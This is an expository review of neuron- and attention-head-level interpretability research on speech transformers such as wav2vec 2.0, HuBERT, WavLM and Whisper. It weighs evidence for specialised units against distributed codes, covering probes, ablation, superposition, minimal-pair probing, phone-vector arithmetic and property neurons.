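# Neurons and attention heads in speech transformers: specialised units or distributed patterns?

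## Inside a speech transformer, and what "specialised" and "distributed" mean

A speech transformer is a neural network that processes recorded speech using the transformer architecture, which is also used in text language models. These networks transcribe and translate speech, identify speakers and process audio for voice assistants. Well-known examples are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from Facebook (now Meta), WavLM from Microsoft and Whisper from OpenAI. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network does well at a prediction task, without engineers writing in rules of pronunciation or grammar. Researchers can then infer a good deal about the sounds, words and grammar of a recording from the network's internal activity.

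Researchers do not yet know where in the network that knowledge is stored. A few specialised parts might each handle one property, such as the vowel in "cat" or the plural. Or the knowledge might lie in a pattern across hundreds of parts, none of which reveals much alone. The answer matters for changing a network as well as understanding it. An engineer can switch off or turn up a specialised part directly, but altering a distributed pattern may disturb everything else that uses the same parts.

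### One second of speech

These models take in audio as a waveform, a list of 16,000 numbers, or samples, per second. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shortens this list with seven convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide along the signal. One layer moves in steps of five and the other six in steps of two, so the output advances 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, at a time. Each output vector covers a 25-millisecond window, called a frame, and a second of speech yields 49 frames. A vowel that lasts a tenth of a second covers about five frames, and a short word perhaps twenty.

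Whisper produces frames at nearly the same rate, but it first converts the waveform to a mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands with one column every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). A convolution with a step of two then reduces the 100 columns per second to 50 frames per second. MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT that needs less computation and is used in neuron studies, also starts from a mel spectrogram. Its 20-millisecond version joins neighbouring columns in pairs, as *Is Smaller Always Faster?* (2022) describes.

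The frames then enter a stack of transformer blocks, twelve in the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Between blocks, each frame is a vector of 768 numbers. Every block updates this vector with attention, then with a feed-forward step.

Attention moves information between frames. An attention head multiplies each frame's vector by three learned matrices to get a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. It then computes, for every pair of frames *i* and *j*, a weight

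*a*ᵢⱼ ∝ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights for each frame *i* sum to one. The head's output at frame *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ. If the query at frame 30 matches the key at frame 10, the head copies information from frame 10 to frame 30. Baevski and colleagues give each block of their base model eight heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices.

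The feed-forward step treats every frame separately. With bias terms left out, it is

FFN(x) = f(xW₁ᵀ)W₂.

Here x is the frame's vector of 768 numbers, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices, each with 3,072 rows and 768 columns. The product xW₁ᵀ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The function f acts on each number separately. It may be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or GELU, a smooth alternative. Multiplying the result by W₂ gives 768 numbers, which the block adds to the frame's vector. The hidden layer is four times as wide as the frame's vector, which is the usual ratio in transformers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

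From here on, "neuron" means one of those 3,072 hidden coordinates. The base model has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons and 96 attention heads. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more broadly, for a single dimension of any component's output, including the vectors between blocks, so two studies of the same network can count very different numbers of neurons. Size labels also differ between model families. Whisper "Small" matches the base wav2vec 2.0 in depth and width, while Whisper "Base" has six layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

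### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The feed-forward formula has a second reading. Write **k**ᵢ for row *i* of W₁ and **v**ᵢ for row *i* of W₂. Then

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(x · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ.

Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a template, its key, and adds another vector, its value, in proportion to the match. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas those of an attention head change with the input. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed this key-value reading of neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and tested it on a text model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to say what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the lowest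 layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

The study's other results weaken this evidence for specialisation. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and they saw only the top 25 passages, so their findings don't show what a neuron does at moderate strength. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer as a whole favoured a word that no individual neuron's value favoured. Neurons with recognisable triggers can therefore still produce their output jointly.

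In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the key-value interpretation to speech. They measured activity in the hidden layer because each coordinate there records how well one key matches the frame. The values are harder to interpret in speech. Geva and colleagues could translate a text model's values into words because the model has a vocabulary at its output, which a model trained only on audio lacks.

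### What the model families train on

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are self-supervised, meaning that they train on audio without transcripts. Baevski and colleagues hide about half the frames. For each hidden frame the network has to pick the correct sound code out of 101 candidates, and the 100 wrong ones come from other hidden frames of the same recording. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, use fixed labels instead. They sort all frames into 100 clusters by acoustic similarity and train the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. Then they cluster the activations in the sixth layer of that network into 500 groups and train a new round on the improved labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, keep HuBERT's scheme but spoil the input: they mix noise or a second talker into a fifth of the recordings, and the network must still predict the labels of the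 main speaker's clean speech.

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. Its encoder turns the audio into frame vectors, and its decoder produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after special markers for the language and the task, transcription or translation. Audio language models connect an audio encoder to a large text language model and are trained to respond in text to recordings and written instructions.

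These differences affect how surprising a specialised unit would be. HuBERT's training labels already correlate with speech sounds, so neurons for individual sounds are roughly what one would expect. The labels don't mark nouns or plurals, so neurons for those would be more surprising. A grammar unit would be less surprising in Whisper's decoder or in an audio language model, where it may have been learned entirely from text. Whisper's decoder is also explicitly trained to identify the language being spoken, while HuBERT is not.

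### Levels of language, and what lies outside them

Linguists describe speech at several levels. The lowest one here is the phone, a single speech sound, and phones make up words. Morphology concerns the form of words, such as the ending that turns "follow" into "followed". Syntax concerns relations between words. For example, English requires "a student is", with a singular verb for a singular subject. Meaning includes negation, which turns "I will come to lunch" into the opposite claim, "I will not come to lunch". Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, uses these examples to show how much of grammar is all-or-nothing, and then gives cases that are less clear-cut. "Not unhappy" does not mean "happy", and English allows both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are".

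In speech, linguistic levels also span different lengths of time. A phone occupies a few neighbouring frames, but agreement links a subject to a verb that may come a second (fifty frames) later. A neuron can detect agreement at the verb only if attention has already carried the subject's grammatical number there. A method that analyses each frame separately may therefore do well on phones but miss syntax, even when the model handles syntax correctly.

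Recordings also carry information that belongs to none of these levels: who is speaking, the pitch of the voice, the speaker's emotion, and which language it is. Much of the neuron-level work on speech concerns these non-linguistic properties. Lin and colleagues, for example, study phones, gender and pitch, of which only phones are linguistic. "Gender" in these studies means the speaker's gender, not the grammatical category that article, noun and adjective share in Spanish *las partes interesadas*. There is reason to expect different answers for linguistic and non-linguistic properties. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to draw on all layers at once, the models relied more on the lower layers of base-size networks for speaker tasks and more on the upper layers for content tasks. Finding a neuron for female voices is therefore weak evidence about how the same network represents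 plurals.

### Four tests

The word "specialised" bundles together several claims, and a unit (a neuron or an attention head) can satisfy one without the others.

A unit is selective for a property if it responds to that property and little else. It is sufficient if an observer can read the property from that unit alone, and necessary if removing it damages the network's handling of the property. A specialised neuron should also track the property better than an arbitrary direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. If random mixtures track the property just as well, the single neuron was a poor choice of unit.

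Most tests use one of three tools. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations to predict a property. Ablation sets a unit's output to zero, or to its average, and measures the resulting loss in performance. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced on a different input and checks whether the output changes to match that input. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) insert activations from a vacuum cleaner recording while the network processes a rain recording, and the classifier's answer changes to "vacuum cleaner".

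A fully specialised unit is selective for one property and necessary for it, and removing the unit harms only that property. In a distributed pattern, many units carry the property together and none identifies it alone. Boleda's standard for "near-discrete" behaviour is weaker than full specialisation. It requires a small part of the network to be causally involved in processing one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, but other parts may be involved too. Some disagreements in this field arise because writers apply different standards.

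In practice, a unit can be selective without being necessary, and the clearest evidence comes from image recognition. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how selective units were for a class of image with how much the network's performance fell without them. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance, and in early layers the more selective units tended to matter less. In reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing one selective unit can badly hurt recognition of particular classes. The two results are compatible because a loss confined to a few classes barely changes the overall average. An experimenter who removes a supposed [s] neuron from a speech model should therefore count errors on [s], since the overall word error rate is a poor measure of the neuron's importance for that sound.

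Earlier work had also compared single neurons with arbitrary directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them, and concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by applying a random rotation to a layer's activations and having the next layer begin by undoing it. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes each axis of the layer a mixture of the original neurons. If single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations, the new axes should be just as interpretable. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that they were significantly less interpretable, and that the best single unit matched most visual concepts better than the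 best mixture did. So in image networks, at least, single neurons were more meaningful units than Szegedy and colleagues had concluded.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the vectors between transformer blocks have no preferred axes, because one could rotate them all, adjust the surrounding matrices and get a network that behaves identically. They would not call the coordinates of these vectors neurons. In the hidden layer, by contrast, f acts on each coordinate separately, which somewhat encourages properties to line up with single neurons, though they stress that this alignment often fails.

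### A layer of four neurons

An invented layer with four neurons shows how the tests can disagree. It processes frames of three kinds, [s], [m] and vowels, each either quiet or loud, and the neurons take these values:

| Frame | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet [s] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| loud [s] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quiet [m] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| loud [m] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
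| quiet vowel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| loud vowel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the next layer detects [s] when neurons 1 and 2 add up to more than 0.5, and a vowel when neuron 3 minus neuron 4 is more than 0.5.

Neuron 1 is perfectly selective for [s], and its value alone is sufficient to sort every frame correctly. A random mixture of all four neurons would usually do worse. Yet removing neuron 1 changes nothing, because neuron 2 still brings the sum to 1. An experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though removing both abolishes [s]. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this kind of redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. Testing every group of neurons instead is impractical. One layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs, and Sajjad and colleagues note that the general search over combinations is computationally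 intractable.

Vowels are encoded differently, as a direction. Neuron 3 minus neuron 4 equals 1 for every vowel and 0 for everything else. Neuron 3 alone responds to vowels but also to loud consonants, and no cut-off on its value separates the two. Neuron 4 tracks loudness and contains no information about vowels, but if it is removed, the network mistakes loud [s] and loud [m] for vowels. Neuron 4 is therefore necessary for identifying vowels, but neither selective nor sufficient for them. The same problem can arise in speech research with a neuron that tracks the pitch of the speaker's voice. Removing it may damage phone recognition, and a careless researcher would then mistake it for a phone neuron.

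### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neuron 3 in the invented layer is a mild example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated properties. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), such neurons are one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions as the basic unit. Neuroscientists had already found something similar in population codes, in which many cells jointly encode a quantity, notably in the motor cortex.

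The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the packing of more features than a layer has neurons. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents.) Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared difference between y and x. With five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the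 corners of a pentagon.

Features packed this way interfere with each other. Corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative bias b can suppress the rest. When two features are active at once, the errors add up, so the packing is useful only when features are rare. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the limit for the same toy network: feature directions can stay at right angles until there are more features than dimensions, and then they have to overlap. Large layers have much more room for slight overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

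Speech has the kind of sparsity that favours superposition, since any given phone is absent from most frames. But Lin and colleagues work with 39 English phones, and a hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, so a shortage of neurons cannot be the reason phones share them. If phones do share neurons, the cause must be the many other things a layer represents, such as words, phonetic contexts and voices, or training that did not favour keeping phones separate.

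Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what their toy results imply for real networks, and recent work on text models gives some reason not to give up on neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred feed-forward neurons were enough to control a text model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. That is many more than a single "plural neuron", but still a tiny share of the network. Sajjad and colleagues call neurons that represent a concept singly "focused" neurons, and those that represent it in combination "group" neurons.

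## What whole layers encode

Much of the evidence that speech transformers learn grammar comes from probes that read a whole layer at once. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an unusually broad test of this kind from minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one word or ending, only one of which is acceptable. They took written pairs from two existing collections, BLiMP for grammar (67 tasks, 67,000 pairs) and COMPS for everyday concepts (4 tasks, 49,300 pairs), with tasks covering four levels. They then used a text-to-speech program to turn all 116,300 pairs into audio.

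| Level | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve. | Mark figured out who most governments appreciate Steve. |
| Syntax–semantics interface | Even Suzanne has really joked around. | Even Suzanne has ever joked around. |
| Morphology | The hospital appreciates Claire. | The hospitals appreciates Claire. |
| Conceptual meaning | A kettle is used for boiling. | A hammer is used for boiling. |

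The 16 models included wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the encoders of Whisper and other speech recognisers, the encoders of two audio language models (Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio), and EnCodec, a network that compresses audio. For each layer, He and colleagues averaged the frame vectors over the sentence to get a single vector h̄ and trained a logistic regression on it:

P(acceptable) = σ(w · h̄ + b).

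Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The self-supervised models scored above 90 per cent on syntax and the interface tasks, between 80 and 90 per cent on morphology, and around 60 per cent on concepts. EnCodec stayed at chance. The self-supervised models matched or beat the speech recognisers' encoders at every level, although they were trained without text.

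Syntax became readable in the lower-middle layers and usually peaked in the upper-middle ones, while morphology often appeared only near the top. Accuracy then fell sharply over the last few layers of the self-supervised models, but held steady or kept rising in Whisper and the audio language models. He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a self-supervised model specialise in its training task, predicting hidden stretches of audio.

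An older experiment, *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023), supports that explanation. It found the same late dip in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not in a variant of wav2vec 2.0 retrained to match spoken captions with pictures. The dip returned when the retraining also included the original prediction task. The two studies disagree about the effect of training on transcription. Shen and colleagues got higher scores on one of their syntax probes from wav2vec 2.0 after it was trained to transcribe, whereas He and colleagues found self-supervised models ahead of speech recognisers. Shen and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it tests the same network before and after the extra training.

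He and colleagues also trained probes on single frames up to a second before and after the start of the critical word, the one that differs between the two sentences. In the self-supervised models, accuracy on syntax peaked 500 to 600 milliseconds before the critical word began. They suggest this is due to coarticulation, the way speakers adjust one sound in preparation for the next. But half a second is 25 frames, longer than a short word, which seems too long for coarticulation.

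The early peak could have more ordinary explanations, and He and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove anticipation. Attention in these encoders runs in both directions, so a frame can hold information copied from a later word. The synthesiser also has the full text before it produces the first sound, so the two recordings may already differ slightly before the critical word. All the sentences are in English and in one studio-quality synthetic voice, so nobody can tell from these data whether the timing would hold in natural speech.

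### Grammar or just words?

A probe can sometimes score high on a syntax task without information about syntax. In pairs like the first in the table, the acceptable sentence has "that" where the unacceptable one has "who", so a probe that only detects "who" would pass.

He et al. argue that minimal pairs force a probe to rely on the grammatical rule, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. That holds for a model that only judges which sentence is more probable, but not for a classifier trained on many pairs with the same contrast, because the classifier can learn which word marks the bad sentence. A fairer task would also include sentences where "who" is correct, such as "Mark figured out who most governments appreciate", so that the probe has to detect whether the verb has an object.

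Detecting a single word or ending works as a shortcut in some tasks more than in others. It works when the contrast is always "ever" against "really". It works for subject-verb agreement only if the errors all go the same way; if some pairs contrast "hospitals appreciates" with "hospital appreciates" and others "hospital appreciate" with "hospitals appreciate", no single word or ending gives the answer. In the conceptual tasks the swapped noun changes from pair to pair, so a word detector should do badly. The results for the levels follow roughly the same order, so part of the reported gap between form and meaning may reflect how well the shortcut works in each task.

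Results from untrained networks suggest the same. With random weights, many of the models scored above chance on syntax and interface tasks but stayed near chance on concepts. Some answers can be inferred from the sound of the recordings alone. He and colleagues correct for this with a "selection score", which simplifies to 2A(1 − U), where A is the trained network's accuracy and U the untrained network's. An accuracy of 90 per cent therefore gives a score of 72 if the untrained network reaches 60 per cent. The correction removes the advantage that comes from acoustics, but it would still give full credit to a network that learned to recognise the word "who" during training.

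Shen and colleagues had built a comparison with plain vocabulary into their experiment. One of their probes predicted the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, meaning how many levels of phrases sit inside other phrases. The other tested whether sentences with similar trees, ignoring the words in them, also had similar layer vectors. They ran both on layer vectors and on a "bag of words", a record of which words a sentence contains without their order. In the middle layers, the speech models' vectors combined with a simple word count predicted tree depth better than the bag of words did. But the bag of words did well enough for them to conclude that most of the syntactic information in speech models is tied up with vocabulary. *Beyond Decodability*, a study from 2026, still treats this overlap as a possible explanation for successful syntax probes. <br>

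The worry that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises matters only if speech models recognise words, which was itself uncertain. A probe can identify "cat" from a network that represents the sounds [k], [æ] and [t], even if the network doesn't represent the word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tried to separate word representations from sound representations in the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. In essence, they computed the average vector for each phone, subtracted it from every frame of that phone, and trained a word probe on what remained. They then did the same with pairs and triples of neighbouring phones.

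The subtraction removed much of the phone information. In HuBERT's ninth layer, a phone probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 28 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for always guessing the most common phone. Before any subtraction, the word probe, which chose among 8,217 words, was right for somewhat over 90 per cent of frames in the best layers (the ninth and tenth in HuBERT, the seventh and eighth in wav2vec 2.0). Subtracting single phones left that pattern in place. Subtracting triples lowered accuracy considerably more, particularly for words of three to six phones, but the best layers stayed well above the 50 per cent achievable by knowing the three phones and guessing the most likely word.

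These layers therefore contain information about the word beyond its nearest sounds. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that this information may only reflect a longer stretch of sound, and that their test can't show whether the network represents a word's meaning or grammatical role. Either way, the result makes the syntax probes harder to interpret, because the upper-middle layers, where He and colleagues usually found syntax most readable, are also where a probe can most easily tell which word is being spoken.

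Two papers use better-controlled materials. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) compares the final [z] in "daughters", where it marks a plural, "enters", where it marks a verb, and "haze", where it is part of the word itself. Because the sound is the same in all three, the comparison can separate a model's sensitivity to morphology from its sensitivity to sound. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) includes a test with homophones, words that sound identical but differ in meaning, which a model can tell apart only from context.

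### Why a layer probe cannot locate a unit

He and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish a distributed pattern from a handful of specialised channels or attention heads. This is because the term w · h̄ is a weighted sum of all the layer's coordinates, and the accuracy measures how well that sum separates the sentences, however many coordinates contribute to it.

A linear probe on a whole layer can score the same whether the layer has one specialised coordinate or a distributed pattern. Suppose an invented layer has 768 coordinates, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. If one coordinate is on average 2.56 higher for acceptable sentences and the others don't vary with acceptability, the best linear probe scores 90 per cent. If the same signal is spread evenly, so that every coordinate is on average 2.56/√768 ≈ 0.09 higher, the best probe still scores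 90 per cent, but a probe restricted to any one coordinate would score only about 52 per cent.

Inspecting the weights would distinguish these two cases, and some researchers rank neurons that way. But He and colleagues' probes read the vectors between blocks, not the hidden-layer neurons, and the coordinates of those vectors have no special status, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. The vectors also contain the summed output of all heads and neurons up to that point, and the sum alone doesn't show what each one contributed.

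Averaging over the sentence further obscures what individual units do. A unit that responds for ten frames at the verb of a three-second sentence contributes only a fifteenth of its peak to the average. Yet He and colleagues got their best scores by averaging, and no single position in the sentence reliably matched them. The information is therefore at least partly spread over time, but this does not show whether it is also spread over neurons.

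### Readable information and behaviour

A probe can also succeed on information that the network makes little use of. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with grammatical behaviour in 32 text models. One of their three syntax probes learns a matrix B such that, for any two words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between the words in the sentence's tree.

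One can rebuild the tree from these distances and count how many of its links are right. The behavioural test was BLiMP, which checks whether each model gives the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability.

Models with better probe scores were not reliably better at grammar. Across all of BLiMP, this probe's score accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The researchers then took four hard sets of pairs and checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success at choosing the right sentence in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. Two of the probes did predict accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself". But a control probe,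 trained on word similarity with syntax kept out, also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so isolated correlations like these mean little.

The result doesn't apply directly to the probes used by He and colleagues, which learn acceptability rather than reconstruct a tree. Agarwal and colleagues also made no interventions, so they can't conclude that the models ignore the information their probes found. Still, a layer score of 90 per cent is weak evidence that a speech model applies the grammatical rule.

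Internal measures and output agree in one small case involving speech sounds. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) synthesised sounds in 11 steps from [l] to [r] and placed them after other consonants. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr", and listeners are biased towards hearing an ambiguous sound as the one that English allows. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe speech showed the same bias, switching to "R" at step 4 after [t] but only at step 6 after [s]. The bias appeared in the layer vectors from about the fourth layer. It was absent from an untrained network and from one trained on non-speech sounds.

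### Arithmetic with phones

The probes so far measure how much information a layer encodes. Other studies examine how the layer arranges that information, and they give the most direct evidence for shared, distributed codes. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*, tested whether sounds that differ in the same way in pronunciation also differ in the same way in the layer vector. Speakers make [d] and [t] with the tongue in the same place, but their vocal folds vibrate for [d]. This difference, called voicing, also separates [b] from [p], which are both made with the lips. If voicing is a direction in the layer, subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] should isolate it, and adding the result to the vector for [p] should give the vector for [b].

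Two invented layers with two coordinates each show the arithmetic.

| Phone | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| [t] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| [d] | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| [p] | (0, 1) | (−0.7, 0.7) |
| [b] | (1, 1) | (0, 1.4) |

In layer A, [d] − [t] + [p] = (1, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is [b]. In layer B, (0.7, 0.7) − (0, 0) + (−0.7, 0.7) = (0, 1.4), which is again [b].

Real vectors never match exactly, so Choi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the vector for [b]. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted an analogy as a success if this similarity was higher than the similarity between [b] and random other phones, and lower than the similarity between two recordings of [b]. HuBERT's best layer succeeded on 94 per cent of 236 sets of four English phones, WavLM's on 92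 per cent and wav2vec 2.0's on 61 per cent. A mel spectrogram succeeded on none. On recordings from 95 other languages, WavLM, which was trained only on English, reached 93 per cent, but HuBERT dropped to 45 per cent.

The criterion is lenient, because the result only has to be more similar to [b] than a random phone is, and need not be the closest to [b]. Meeting it still rules out every phone having its own direction at right angles to all the others, because [d] − [t] + [p] would then have a similarity of zero to [b], no better than a random phone. So these layers reuse components such as voicing across phones.

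The components also come in degrees. Choi and colleagues added multiples of eight such directions to WavLM's final layer and trained a second network, a vocoder, to turn the altered vectors back into sound. For all eight, acoustic measurements changed as phonetics predicts. Adding the nasal direction to [b], for example, weakened its burst and introduced a low murmur. Adding the lip-rounding direction to the vowel [i] lowered its resonances, although English has no rounded vowel of that type. These results show what a vocoder can recover from the vectors, but not that WavLM itself relies on these directions, since no later layer uses the final layer's output.

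### Keeping neighbouring phones apart

A frame's vector also encodes information about the phones around it. If the voicing of [d] and that of the vowel before it were added along the same direction, you couldn't tell from the sum which phone was voiced. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, found that the models use different directions for different positions, which prevents this confusion.

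The researchers took the middle frame of each phone and computed one voicing direction for the current phone and another for the previous one:

v⁰ = mean(frames whose own phone is voiced) − mean(frames whose own phone is voiceless)

v⁻¹ = mean(frames whose previous phone is voiced) − mean(frames whose previous phone is voiceless).

They repeated this for the next phone, for phones two places away, and for seven other properties. The directions for different positions were nearly perpendicular, but the properties related to one another in much the same way at each position. For example, "high" and "low" pointed in roughly opposite directions at every position. The vectors were shorter for more distant phones, so a frame carries the most information about its own phone.

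In the 1,024 dimensions of these large models, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, so near-right angles are not very remarkable on their own. The finding is still informative because the model could have reused one voicing direction for all positions, and it didn't. The layout also follows the phones. As a recording crosses from a voiceless phone to a voiced one, the evidence that the *next* phone is voiced falls and the evidence that the *current* phone is voiced rises. On average, the two curves cross at the boundary that human annotators marked. A fixed window of time would not produce that alignment.

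Both studies describe directions, and a direction may still lie along a few coordinates. In layer A of the table, voicing is given by the first coordinate alone, which is 1 for [d] and [b] and 0 for [t] and [p]. In layer B, which is layer A turned by 45 degrees, neither coordinate identifies voicing by itself, because the first is 0 for both voiced [b] and voiceless [t], and the second is 0.7 for both voiced [d] and voiceless [p]. Turning a space leaves its angles and distances unchanged, so the arithmetic works equally well in both layers, and cosine similarities cannot be used to tell which kind of layer a speech model has.

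Feed-forward neurons add their value vectors to these frame vectors. A single neuron whose value vector points along the voicing direction could supply all of the voicing information, or several hundred neurons could each contribute a small share. Both would produce the same direction in the layer, so telling them apart requires measuring the activity of individual neurons.

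## Counting when neurons fire

One way to measure individual neurons is to count how often each is active during each phone. Lin and colleagues did this for phones, speaker gender and pitch in MelHuBERT, the version of HuBERT that works from a mel spectrogram. They call the neurons they found "property neurons". The method needs recordings with a phone label on every frame, but no probe.

### From frames to property neurons

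To count, one first has to decide when a neuron is active, or "fires". With ReLU that is easy, because every value is either zero or positive. GELU rarely outputs exactly zero, so Lin and colleagues rank the neurons instead. In each frame they sort the 3,072 hidden neurons by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, and count the top 1 per cent, about 31 neurons, as firing. Because this number is fixed, the average neuron fires in 1 per cent of frames whatever the speaker is saying, and they take 1 per cent as the chance level. The procedure then has four steps:

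1. For each neuron and each phone, compute p(fires | phone), the share of that phone's frames in which the neuron fires.
2. Keep the neuron for that phone if the share is above 1 per cent.
3. Sort the 39 phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. Put a neuron on a group's list if it passed step 2 for at least 80 per cent of the group's phones.
4. Remove every neuron that is on more than one list.

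Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recordings contain 20,000 frames of the vowel [ah] and that a neuron fires in 1,000 of them. Its rate for [ah] is 5 per cent, so it passes. If it also passes for 12 other vowels, its total is 13 out of 15, which is above the 80 per cent threshold of 12, so it goes on the vowel list. Suppose it passes for only four voiced consonants, perhaps the vowel-like [r], [l], [w] and [y], and for no unvoiced ones. It is then on no other list, so it counts as a vowel neuron.

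This neuron would be a poor vowel detector on its own, because it stays silent in 19 out of 20 frames of [ah]. It is still informative when it does fire. If it fires in 5 per cent of all vowel frames and 0.5 per cent of other frames, and vowels make up 40 per cent of the speech, then

P(vowel | fires) = 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87.

So a property neuron can be selective for vowels without being enough to identify them, and the network would need many such neurons to cover every vowel frame. In one of the experiments below, the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch made up about a fifth of all neurons, or roughly 600 per layer.

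For gender, Lin and colleagues compute neurons' firing rates for each phone separately for women and men. A neuron counts as "female" if it meets the firing-rate criterion for at least 80 per cent of the phones when women say them, but for less than 80 per cent when men do. For pitch, they use three ranges, divided at about 129 and 180 hertz, and leave out unvoiced consonants, which have no pitch.

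### Which layers separate which properties

Step 2 gives each phone a pattern of ones and zeros that records which neurons passed. Before picking out property neurons, Lin and colleagues used these patterns to draw a map on which phones with similar patterns lie close together. Nasal consonants ended up near one another, as did diphthongs (vowels that glide from one quality to another). Semi-vowels such as [w] fell between the vowels and the consonants. Similar phones therefore share many neurons, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that different phones share components such as voicing.

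To measure how well the map separates the groups, they used the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Phones formed good clusters in every layer of MelHuBERT, and the tightest in layer 8. The clusters for gender and pitch were tight only in the first two layers and the last.

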